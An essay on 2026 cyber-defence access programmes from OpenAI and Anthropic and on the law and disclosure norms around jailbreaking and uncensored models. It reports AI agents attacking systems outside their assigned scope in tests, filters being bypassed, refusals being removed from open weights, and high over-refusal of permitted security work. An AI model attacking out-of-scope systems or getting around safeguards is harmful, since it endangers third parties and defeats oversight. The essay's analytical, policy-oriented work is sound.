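OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), individuals could verify their identity, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask for an invitation. The programme did not allow data theft, malware creation, or destructive or unauthorised testing.

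At first, OpenAI's safety checks could restrict a whole account, and a flagged user had to join the programme to regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead, and wanted very few users to need the programme. By April it was planning for far more users, and *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often and to analyse programs without their source code.

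GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), it differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing less, not in being more capable. OpenAI illustrated the access levels with a known flaw in web software. Standard GPT-5.5 would not write a proof of concept. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote one but would not run it against a live website, and GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared to run it against one. OpenAI said its safeguards would still block approved users from stealing credentials, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems. In June, CyberMaterial reported that an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber was available to only about 30 partners.

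In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme, by then part of its Daybreak security products, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removed the provider filter from the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red gave access to a new specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*, reports that OpenAI rated the model "Critical", the highest level on its cyber risk scale, and at first offered it only to selected Red customers.

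The effect of approval now depends on the model as well as the tier. According to OpenAI, at the end of November Blue reduced refusals on several older models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but made no difference on the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra. Users need Red for that model, and individuals can't apply for it. Approval also changes nothing until an administrator enables Daybreak and the user turns it on for a request, so an approved user may still get the standard refusals without realising why.

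### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's three tiers

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, while withholding the model from the public. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that the company would add about 150 more. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) lists Microsoft, Nvidia and Google among the first participants, and power, water and healthcare companies among the later ones. It also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access.

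Other security professionals could apply to a separate Cyber Verification Program. In July, Anthropic described it as a free programme for its Opus and Sonnet models, with a single level of access. On 6 October the company merged the two programmes, and members can use Mythos as well as Opus and Sonnet, with safeguards that depend on their tier. Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work".

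| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Fewer refusals on the newest general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | No |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, red teaming, vulnerability research | Yes |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Yes |
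| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Yes |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Offensive testing of systems such as power grids | Yes |

An independent malware analyst may therefore do better with Anthropic, whose lowest tier covers its latest models. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. Some companies pay for denial-of-service tests of their own systems, so even the top tier doesn't cover everything an owner might consent to.

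Google's approach is less well documented. Riley reports that when Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in September, it gave vetted defenders access first. However, defenders who get a model early may still have requests refused by its filter. Microsoft is involved mainly through other companies' models. It takes part in Glasswing and hosts Claude on its Foundry platform, where customers can apply for any of Anthropic's tiers.

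### What applicants have to prove

Both companies check identity documents. Willison (2026) notes that individuals joining OpenAI's programme submitted a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processed. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number.

For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence that the applicant already does this kind of work. An established testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply a redacted contract, a report or a client reference from the past year. An in-house team needs evidence of its employer's security programme and of its own skill.

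Most of the remaining requirements are meant to keep unauthorised people from using approved accounts. OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys since September. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices and staff background checks for the two higher tiers, and will extend the login requirement to Defense Access from 15 December. Riley adds that programs using GPT-6 Cyber must by default connect from networks approved in advance. A criminal who steals a tester's password would therefore also need the tester's key or network.

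Anthropic relies on organisations to attest that they have these controls. An attestation is easier to fake than a passport, but it gives Anthropic grounds to remove a customer who lied.

### Monitoring and passing access on

Members of Anthropic's programme accept closer monitoring in exchange for fewer refusals, and LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) focuses on this trade. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Some organisations are already exempt, and the company is preparing a system that would let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control.

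Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, an arrangement under which the company does not store a customer's requests. In April OpenAI warned that it might restrict permissive models for customers with this arrangement, because it would have less insight into what they were doing. Customers with zero data retention must now set up an additional safety-processing system before using GPT-6 Cyber.

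These conditions are a problem for the people most likely to need the programmes, because their requests can include a client's unpatched flaws or stolen passwords. A team that can't send such material to a provider will still have to run a model privately.

Both companies forbid members to pass their access on. OpenAI bans resale, and only its approved partners may build Daybreak into products for outside customers. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), these partners, which include Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, can use the models in client work, but access stays with the partner.

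Anthropic similarly requires firms that serve clients to have their own staff operate the model and to give clients only finished work that the staff have reviewed. In October, Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for products built on the programme. By early December it was accepting them for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. These controls are much tighter than those most sellers of uncensored models seem to apply.

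### Getting round the safeguards that remain

Approved members must still follow the companies' ordinary rules. OpenAI requires members to accept its Cyber Abuse Policy, which applies to dual-use work as well as openly malicious work. Anthropic's Usage Policy "still applies in full" to members. Its programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a member who does security work for a biology laboratory gets no extra help with biology.

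Neither company's programme page permits members to jailbreak a model that refuses legitimate work. OpenAI tells blocked members to contact support with a redacted description of the task. Anthropic tells them to check that the work falls within their tier, and lets organisations apply for a higher one. So a penetration tester who has a client's consent still can't treat programme membership as Anthropic's permission to jailbreak Claude. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation.

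Research on the safeguards themselves needs a different kind of permission, which some companies give through safe-harbour rules. These companies promise not to punish researchers who attack a model's filters in good faith.

### How much the programmes reduce refusals

OpenAI published a useful comparison when it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, measuring how often models answered requests for advanced offensive work, such as combining several flaws into one attack.

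| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the provider filter changed the result by half a percentage point, and almost all the improvement came from the specialised training. In *CyberDualEval*, filters caused nearly all the closed models' refusals, but GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all of OpenAI's requests even without a filter. For this kind of work, relaxing only the provider's filter may change very little.

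The comparison is much less informative about ordinary defence, because OpenAI chose requests that Blue isn't meant for and its announcement gives no such figures for malware analysis or incident response. It also measures how many requests were completed, not whether the person asking had a good reason, so a criminal with a Red account would presumably get the same 95% completion rate.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates from leading models. OpenAI said researchers had run into persistent refusals even with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was meant to be the permissive model. It presented that model's successor as the solution. Anthropic still warns approved users to expect some blocks on permitted work, and says it is trying to reduce them.

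GPT-5.6-Cyber also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but scored lower in a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI thinks the model's reports were sometimes too short. The company quotes the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, who said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to finish in weeks. SpecterOps is one of OpenAI's partners, so this testimonial is weaker evidence than a test.

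There is better evidence that approved users find real flaws. Anthropic reported that the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. An early project with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity. Riley reports that Mozilla has fixed many of them. These figures don't separate the effect of fewer refusals from that of a more capable model.

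They also count flaws found, not attacks prevented. When Anthropic (2026) launched another programme for critical infrastructure and open-source software on 8 October, it admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, although finding flaws had become easier than ever.

### Who gets in, and how long they wait

Glasswing had roughly 200 organisations after its June expansion, and OpenAI's April target was much larger. The number of applicants the companies turned away would be a better guide than either figure to whether the programmes are fair.

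The waiting time depends on the tier. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, but says that Red Team applications are taking longer because of high demand. Specialized Access has no target. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, which helps a testing firm with its analysis but not with its exploits. Under the earlier single-level programme, Claude blocked one security researcher in the morning and Anthropic approved their access that afternoon (AppSec Santa, 2026).

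Even a two-day wait is too long for a company that has just discovered an intruder, so incident responders have to join the programme before they need it. Small organisations without a security team are the least likely to have thought of joining in advance.

Independent researchers have the clearest grievance, because skill doesn't qualify them for the offensive tiers. Willison noted in April that OpenAI talked about democratising access but still required a further application for its best security tools. OpenAI has in effect replied that objective checks such as identity verification should replace case-by-case decisions over time, writing that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Yet its current criteria still require someone at OpenAI to judge an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem.

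Anthropic's rules are hard on new and very small firms. A one-person consultancy can't meet the requirement for two certified testers, so it needs an accreditation or a published credit for finding a flaw, as does a firm less than a year old. Red Team Access covers at most 75 people, which is a problem for larger firms. Anthropic partly addresses these problems by noting that its public models still allow tasks such as reviewing code and patching known flaws, and by letting rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

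An applicant's location also affects access. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary of the October changes, notes that Mythos 5.1 was previously open only to some verified American organisations. Anthropic says it considers the legal environment where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities to other uses or compel the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

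These are reasonable concerns, since a government could order a local company to use its account for spying. But an honest tester cannot change their country's laws. Anthropic works with the US government to review every applicant for Specialized Access, so an electricity company outside the United States depends partly on that government for access to the strongest tools. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, including some outside the United States.

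OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, from September, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services in the United States and abroad. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source software in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Subsidies help organisations that can't afford the service, such as hospitals, but not researchers who don't qualify for it.

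### Identity without the owner's consent

These programmes can establish with some confidence who a customer is, whether a firm exists and whether it has tested systems before, but usually not whether the owner of the next target has agreed to a test.

Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that their tests are authorised, but the published requirements don't include submitting each approval. Small firms supply a redacted contract, which shows that an earlier client consented but is no evidence that the next one has. OpenAI relies on legal attestations in much the same way.

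OpenAI's own demonstrations show its models helping without being told whether the system's owner had consented. In May's example, the request named a live website but did not state who owned it. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the site and tested it on a local system. In August, OpenAI presented it as an improvement that GPT-5.6-Cyber would write a program to access protected login data on a Mac, although the request did not mention permission. Both answers could be useful to an authorised tester, and OpenAI had checked the users beforehand.

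A related problem is that an agent may attack systems other than its assigned target. According to *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI trained the model of the same name to stay within "the scope that researchers set". To test this, OpenAI gave models a difficult hacking task surrounded by other services that were deliberately easy to break into. Riley reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked something out of scope in 5.51% of runs, compared with 0.07% for GPT-6 Cyber. With additional safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did not do so in any run.

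This is a large improvement, and it addresses the behaviour that led OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. Most Red customers will still use the older model for now, because GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval. The test also deliberately included tempting targets, so the figure of one in 18 does not predict the rate in normal work.

However, the user defines the scope. If an approved user names a hospital that has never agreed to a test, a model that stays perfectly in scope will still attack the hospital. Better adherence to scope therefore prevents accidents by honest testers but doesn't stop dishonest ones.

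It is hard to tell how often approved users abuse their access. OpenAI mentioned no such case in its announcements about the programme between February and August, but companies rarely publicise misuse when launching a product.

OpenAI wrote in May that wider access would require more confidence in who is using a model, what they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Its partner programme comes closest to covering all three. Partners have a contract with the organisation they are testing and agree the limits of the work with it. They can therefore ask that organisation directly whether a given test is authorised, though OpenAI still has to trust them to do so.

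## What the law permits

In the United States and Britain, the legality of a security test depends mostly on whether the system's owner agreed to it, not on whether the tester used a verified account, an uncensored model or no AI at all. The law is less clear about people who share an uncensored model without attacking anyone, and about researchers who bypass a hosted model's safeguards.

### Authorisation in American law

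The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It also prohibits exceeding authorised access, which means using legitimate access to reach information that is off limits.

The Supreme Court narrowed the second offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he had permission to use. The court held that this did not violate the CFAA, because the offence depends on which parts of a computer a person may enter, whatever their reason for entering. By the same reasoning, good motives don't authorise a tester to go beyond the scope of a contract, for example by breaking into a client's payroll server when the contract covers only its web shop.

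The Justice Department later changed its charging rules to fit the ruling more closely, according to Kaufman & Canoles' *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations*. In May 2022 the department also told federal prosecutors, for the first time, not to charge good-faith security research. The department's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* requires the researcher to access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, to do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and to use the results primarily to make that kind of product or its users safer. Someone who finds flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify, even if they call it research.

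This policy matters mainly to people who test without the owner's permission, since a hired tester already has authorisation. It gives them much less protection than a statute would. The CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors* points out that state prosecutors can still bring charges under state law. A company can still bring a civil claim under the CFAA, as a legal analysis on JD Supra notes. And because the policy is part of the Justice Manual, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) explains, the department can change it without Congress. The 2022 announcement is now in an archive of pages that may be out of date, so a researcher should check the current manual before relying on the policy.

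### British law and its unfinished reform

Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by using a computer to try to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, *Computer Misuse Act*, the person must actually know that the access is unauthorised, and recklessness is not enough.

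The House of Lords heard a case about an employee who was allowed to open certain client accounts but looked at others. It held that this could be an offence only if the employer had clearly defined the limits of the employee's authority. A precise written scope therefore benefits a penetration tester as much as the client.

The knowledge requirement could also matter when a tester uses an AI agent. If an agent leaves its assigned network and breaks into a stranger's server, as agents tried to do in AISI's tests, a tester who neither intended nor expected this probably hasn't committed the section 1 offence. The offence is much more likely if the tester notices and lets the agent continue. No court appears to have decided such a case, and a civil claim for the damage might not depend on what the tester knew.

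The Act has no exception for good intentions. Glen Mangham, whose lawyer called him an ethical hacker, broke into Facebook's computers and altered some programs. Facebook spent $200,000 dealing with it. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to eight months in custody, which the Court of Appeal halved. The appeal judges treated motive as relevant to the sentence.

The British government has promised to change this by adding a legal defence to the Act, which would protect security companies from prosecution when they test an organisation's systems. It announced the plan on 9 December 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of “national reckoning”* (2026). A company that tests with its client's consent already has little to fear from the Act, so the defence would matter most to people who look for flaws without being asked. But according to Martin's *UK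 launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan*, the government's plan does not specify who would qualify or under what conditions. The reform also depends on a National Security Bill that the government had not yet published, according to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026). Researchers will have no new protection until Parliament passes the bill.

The defence may turn out to be narrow. In May, people briefed on the proposals described these limits to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*:

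- The defence would cover only scanning of systems connected to the internet.
- Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, without confirming that it was real.
- They would have to do the work personally.
- Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, about 300 people in a sector of nearly 70,000.

These conditions would make the defence almost useless for research with AI. The proposals didn't address whether a scan by an AI agent counts as the accredited person's own work. Researchers would also have to stop when they found a flaw, so they couldn't produce a proof of concept, which system owners often demand before they act on a report. The government reportedly worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws, and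 that none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals as a result.

### What counts as a hacking tool

Article 6 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), often called the Budapest Convention, requires countries to make it a crime to produce, sell or distribute certain hacking tools. It covers a program "designed or adapted primarily" for committing offences such as illegal access or damage to data, if the person intends it to be used for such an offence. Article 6 excludes tools made or shared for "the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". The treaty binds countries, so a researcher's liability depends on how each country has put it into law. Countries may also opt out of most of the article.

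The word "primarily" was a compromise, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report. The drafters considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors would rarely be able to prove that a tool had no other purpose. They also rejected covering every tool and relying on intent alone. They expected "primarily" to exclude most dual-use tools.

British law goes further. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, reproduced in *Computer misuse offences*, does not require that anyone designed the tool for crime. It creates three offences, each with a maximum of two years in prison:

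- making, adapting or supplying an article, intending someone to use it for a computer misuse offence;
- supplying an article, believing that someone is likely to use it for one;
- obtaining an article, intending to use it for one or to supply it for that purpose.

The second offence is the main risk for an honest researcher because it needs no bad intent. The Crown Prosecution Service advises that the offence requires the supplier to believe, not merely suspect, that criminal use is likely. It tells prosecutors to consider what the article does, whether it is widely used for legitimate purposes, and whether the supplier gave it to "a closed and vetted list of IT security professionals" or posted it openly.

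### Applying these rules to an uncensored model

No court appears to have applied either test to an uncensored model, so this part is analysis rather than settled law.

Model weights may not count as a "computer program" under the convention, since they are numbers that need other software to run them. The British Act avoids this problem by defining an "article" to include any program or data in electronic form.

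Article 6 probably doesn't cover a general chat model whose refusals someone has removed. Removing them adapts the model, but the purpose is to make it answer requests of every kind, so it would be hard to argue that anyone had adapted it primarily for breaking into computers. Lin and colleagues found that descriptions of uncensored models mentioned sexual role-play far more often than offensive cybersecurity.

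A developer who advertises a model for attacks is more exposed to liability, because the advertisement is evidence of what the developer adapted the model for and what they wanted customers to do with it. A developer who advertises to penetration testers can point to the exception for authorised testing, but one who promises ransomware that will get past a victim's defences cannot. A label reading "for educational use only" would not help much if everything else about the product suggested otherwise.

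Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin removed only the refusals for cybersecurity. A model adapted in this way looks more like a hacking tool than one that will answer anything. The exception for authorised testing should protect researchers who do this for legitimate work, but they would be wise to record their purpose.

Under section 3A, the legal risk depends on whether and how the model is shared. Someone who removes refusals for private research, with no criminal purpose, commits none of the three offences. Sharing the model with vetted colleagues closely resembles the prosecutors' example of responsible circulation. Publishing it is riskier, because the publisher knows that some people who download it may be criminals.

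How risky depends on what "likely" means, which the Act does not define. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Hacking tool guidance finally appears* recalls that the Home Office suggested a 50% test while the law was going through Parliament. Even that leaves open what the 50% refers to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 people download a model and each has a 1% chance of using it in a crime. Any particular copy is very unlikely to be misused. But the chance that at least one person misuses the model is

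1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

or more than 99%. On the first reading the publisher is safe, and on the second almost anyone who publishes a popular security tool is a criminal. The prosecutors' questions about legitimate use and the number of installations make more sense on the first reading, or on one that looks at the overall pattern of use. They are guidance, though, and a court could disagree.

Selling access is different because customers use the model without receiving a copy. The convention covers "otherwise making available" a tool, which includes placing it online for others to use, according to the explanatory report. Section 3A refers only to supplying or offering to supply. A prosecutor might find it easier to treat the model's output, rather than the model, as the article. An exploit is a program even if a model wrote it, and a seller who provides one believing that the customer will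 probably use it to attack someone is more clearly at risk of prosecution than one who only hosts a permissive chatbot.

The CFAA has no general offence of supplying hacking tools. An American prosecutor would probably have to show that the publisher conspired with an attacker or deliberately helped one, which is difficult if the publisher has never had contact with the people who download the model.

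### Licences and duties for altered models

A researcher who alters an open-weight model also has to comply with its licence. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Removing ethical guidelines for penetration testing*, the user Below-Average asked whether Meta's policy allowed a company to remove Llama's refusals for lawful penetration tests. Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 3.2 appears to forbid this, because it bans intentionally removing safety measures and makes no exception for security work. The MIT and Apache licences, which many other developers use, allow modification and contain no such ban.

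Breaching a model's licence is a separate legal matter from gaining unauthorised access to a computer. The developer might sue or demand that a website remove the altered model, but a client's consent to a penetration test remains valid even if the tester's model breaches its licence. Whether copyright protects model weights is also unsettled, which affects what a developer could claim from someone who never accepted the licence terms.

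Few other legal duties apply to an altered model itself. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, including documentation and, for the most capable models, assessment of serious risks. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission indicated that someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that trained the original. A laptop can be enough to remove a model's refusals, so someone who publishes an abliterated model will almost never reach that threshold, however many safeguards they removed.

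### Bypassing a hosted model's safeguards

Someone who jailbreaks a hosted model usually breaks the provider's terms of service. The provider can close the account and might sue for breach of contract. Federal prosecution is less likely, because under the Justice Department's 2022 policy, violating an access restriction in a website's terms is not enough on its own to justify charges.

The policy's definition of good-faith research covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which is a poor fit for much work on AI. A researcher who finds a way to read other customers' conversations has clearly found such a flaw, but one who gets a chatbot to produce a racist joke may not have. A team that jailbreaks a model to write emails for a phishing study isn't testing the provider's security, so it can't rely on this policy.

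British law may be stricter. A provider could argue that its terms clearly define the limits of a user's authority, as the House of Lords required employers to do, and that a user who jailbreaks the model knowingly exceeds them. The user could reply that they had permission to use the model and merely typed something the provider disliked. I find the user's argument more convincing when a jailbreak only changes the model's answer, and much less convincing when it exposes someone else's data.

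American researchers have also worried about section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. These works can include software. The Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years, and an existing exemption covers some security research. In 2024 the Office turned down a request to add "trustworthiness" research on AI systems. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson, an official at the Office, explained that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201" and that the decision was not a judgement on the research itself.

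Shira Perlmutter, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, reasoned that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from section 1201. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that she thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to help. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these requests, had supported an exemption. The Librarian of Congress nevertheless adopted Perlmutter's recommendations in full, according to the office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The next round should finish in 2027.

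The refusal to grant an exemption doesn't mean that bypassing an AI model's safeguards is illegal. If Perlmutter is right, section 1201 rarely applies to this research, and an exemption would have changed little because providers could still have banned the researchers. But a company could sue under section 1201, and a court might disagree with her reading of the statute. Such a claim looks weakest against someone who edits an open-weight model, because they already have the whole work and the safeguards don't control access to it.

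### Safe harbours

Since neither Congress nor the Copyright Office has settled the matter, researchers have asked companies for promises instead. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue people who research its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules, and a technical one, in which it promises not to suspend their accounts for doing so. The second promise matters because a company can end a research project by closing an account, without going to court. The paper also suggests letting independent bodies such as universities vet researchers, so that companies can't exclude their critics.

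In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith research as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to waive terms of service that would forbid it. The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls.

A company protects researchers more by authorising their work in advance than by promising not to sue them, because prosecutors can still act despite such a promise. The offences in both the CFAA and the Computer Misuse Act require a lack of authorisation, so authorising the research means that element is missing, at least for the company's own computers.

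A model provider can give permission only on its own behalf. If a researcher reaches the model through another firm's cloud service, that firm may have its own rules and has made the researcher no promises. If a jailbreak reveals someone's personal data, that person and the data protection authorities keep whatever rights they had. A researcher who uses the jailbroken model to enter a hospital's network still needs the hospital's consent.

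## What researchers disclose, report privately and withhold

The law mostly determines whether a researcher may run a test, but custom largely determines what the researcher should do with the results. The best-established custom is coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public.

Suppose a university team removes the refusals from an open-weight model, uses it to search a clinic's booking software, and finds a flaw. The team also discovers wording that gets past a hosted model's safeguards. It now has to decide how to handle the software flaw and the safeguard weakness, and whether to publish the altered model.

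| | Flaw in someone else's software | Weakness in a model's safeguards | Altered model, prompt set or malware sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told first | The software's maker, or a coordination centre if the maker doesn't answer | The model's provider or developer | Often nobody; sometimes reviewers, a hosting site or antivirus companies |
| Who can fix it | The maker, with a patch | The provider of a hosted model; nobody, for open-weight copies already downloaded | Nobody, once others have copies |
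| Usually published | A description, once a patch exists | The type of technique and how often it worked | The method and results, and often the code |
| Usually held back | Working details, until the patch | The exact prompts | Varies from team to team |
| How settled the practice is | Widely followed | Uneven | No agreed rule |

Flaws that AI finds in software mostly fit the existing disclosure system. The software's maker can fix a flaw in the same way whether a person or a model found it, and whether or not the model's refusals had been removed. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, drew on about 2,600 public vulnerability records that name an AI system as the finder, out of 304,028 published since 2018. The true number is probably higher, because finders may not mention the AI.

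### Why deadlines suit patches better than models

Many researchers give vendors a deadline, because a vendor that would rather not fix a flaw can keep asking for more time. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes the best-known deadline, set by Google's Project Zero team. The vendor gets 90 days to release a fix, and Project Zero then waits another 30 days before publishing the details. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings on to vendors, allows 120 days.

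Deadlines work because publishing a flaw becomes less harmful over time. On the first day, everyone who runs the program is exposed. A month after a patch comes out, careful users have installed it, so the details help attackers only against those who haven't.

Delaying publication achieves much less with an open-weight model. Suppose a researcher tells a developer in January about an easy way past a model's refusals, and the developer releases a sturdier version in April. Copies people have already downloaded stay as weak as before. Software users install a patch because it protects them, but someone who wants to exploit this weakness runs their own copy of the model and has no reason to update it, so publishing in April does nearly as much harm as publishing in January. The delay still gives companies that built services on the model time to add their own filters, and a deadline may push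 the developer to do better next time.

Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) write in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* that developers often can't simply patch a model, because fixing it may require prohibitively expensive retraining. Where coordinated disclosure is possible, they recommend contacting those affected 60 to 90 days before publication. For open-weight models, they ask only for a best effort, such as alerting the developer or the site that hosts the model.

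A hosted model is closer to ordinary software because its provider can change or withdraw it for everyone at once. Anthropic did both with Claude Fable 5. After the Amazon researchers got around its filter, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone on 12 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with its replacement filter.

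### What published papers reveal

Happe and Cito studied how researchers who build hacking tools from language models justify their work. They traced recent surveys back to two early papers, then used Google Scholar to find later work that cited either one. They found 16 papers describing 15 prototypes. Both read every paper and noted recurring themes, then compared notes and reread the papers using an agreed list of themes.

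The researchers mentioned ethics for 13 of the 15 prototypes. They generally explained that penetration tests are important but expensive, and that automation could make them more accessible. Many also justified the risk of building an attack tool, most often by arguing that defenders need to prepare for attackers who use AI (60% of the prototypes). For 20%, the researchers said the prototype was not yet good enough for real attacks. A few pointed to similar tools already public, evidence that attackers already use language models, or the value of transparency.

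These defences don't always match the results. One team reported that its system fully succeeded in five of ten test networks and at least partially in nine. In its ethics section, it played down the possible harm by saying that the system had only a few attack capabilities. Happe and Cito rightly call this inconsistent.

Only one of the 16 papers mentioned an ethics board. Ten came with full code and prompts, three included example prompts, two offered material on request, and one provided neither code nor prompts.

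A sample this small can't establish how common any of these practices is. Even if the 15 prototypes were a random sample, 13 out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 96%. The sample also wasn't random. Happe and Cito had written or co-written three of the 16 papers, including one of the two that their search started from, and had released the code for all three. Of the other 13 papers, seven came with full code. The study also counts a single sentence about dual use as a mention of ethics, and it doesn't cover research on jailbreaks.

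Lent and colleagues examined a larger sample of 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacking or defending language models. They found no discussion of ethics in 41 of the papers and no declaration of coordinated disclosure in any. Many of the researchers had little reason to disclose, because they attacked models they had trained themselves or old ones that few people would bother to fix. Some may also have reported privately without mentioning it. But even those who worked on newer commercial models did not make clear whether they had told the companies.

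Disclosure is more common among security researchers. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) analysed 1,154 security papers and found that 257 (22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. Many security papers don't involve a new flaw, so this isn't a compliance rate. The contrast with none of 80 still suggests that researchers follow the norms of the field they trained in, and people from both fields study jailbreaks.

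### Where a jailbreak report goes

A researcher who wants to report a jailbreak may struggle to find anyone who will accept the report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no public reporting channel, though only 8% of those that developed their own models lacked one. Every company that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, but only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them.

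Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because preventing all of them may be impossible. The first reason makes sense for a team that protects customers' accounts, but it is a poor reason to ignore a jailbreak that produces malware, because the malware's victim is somebody outside the session.

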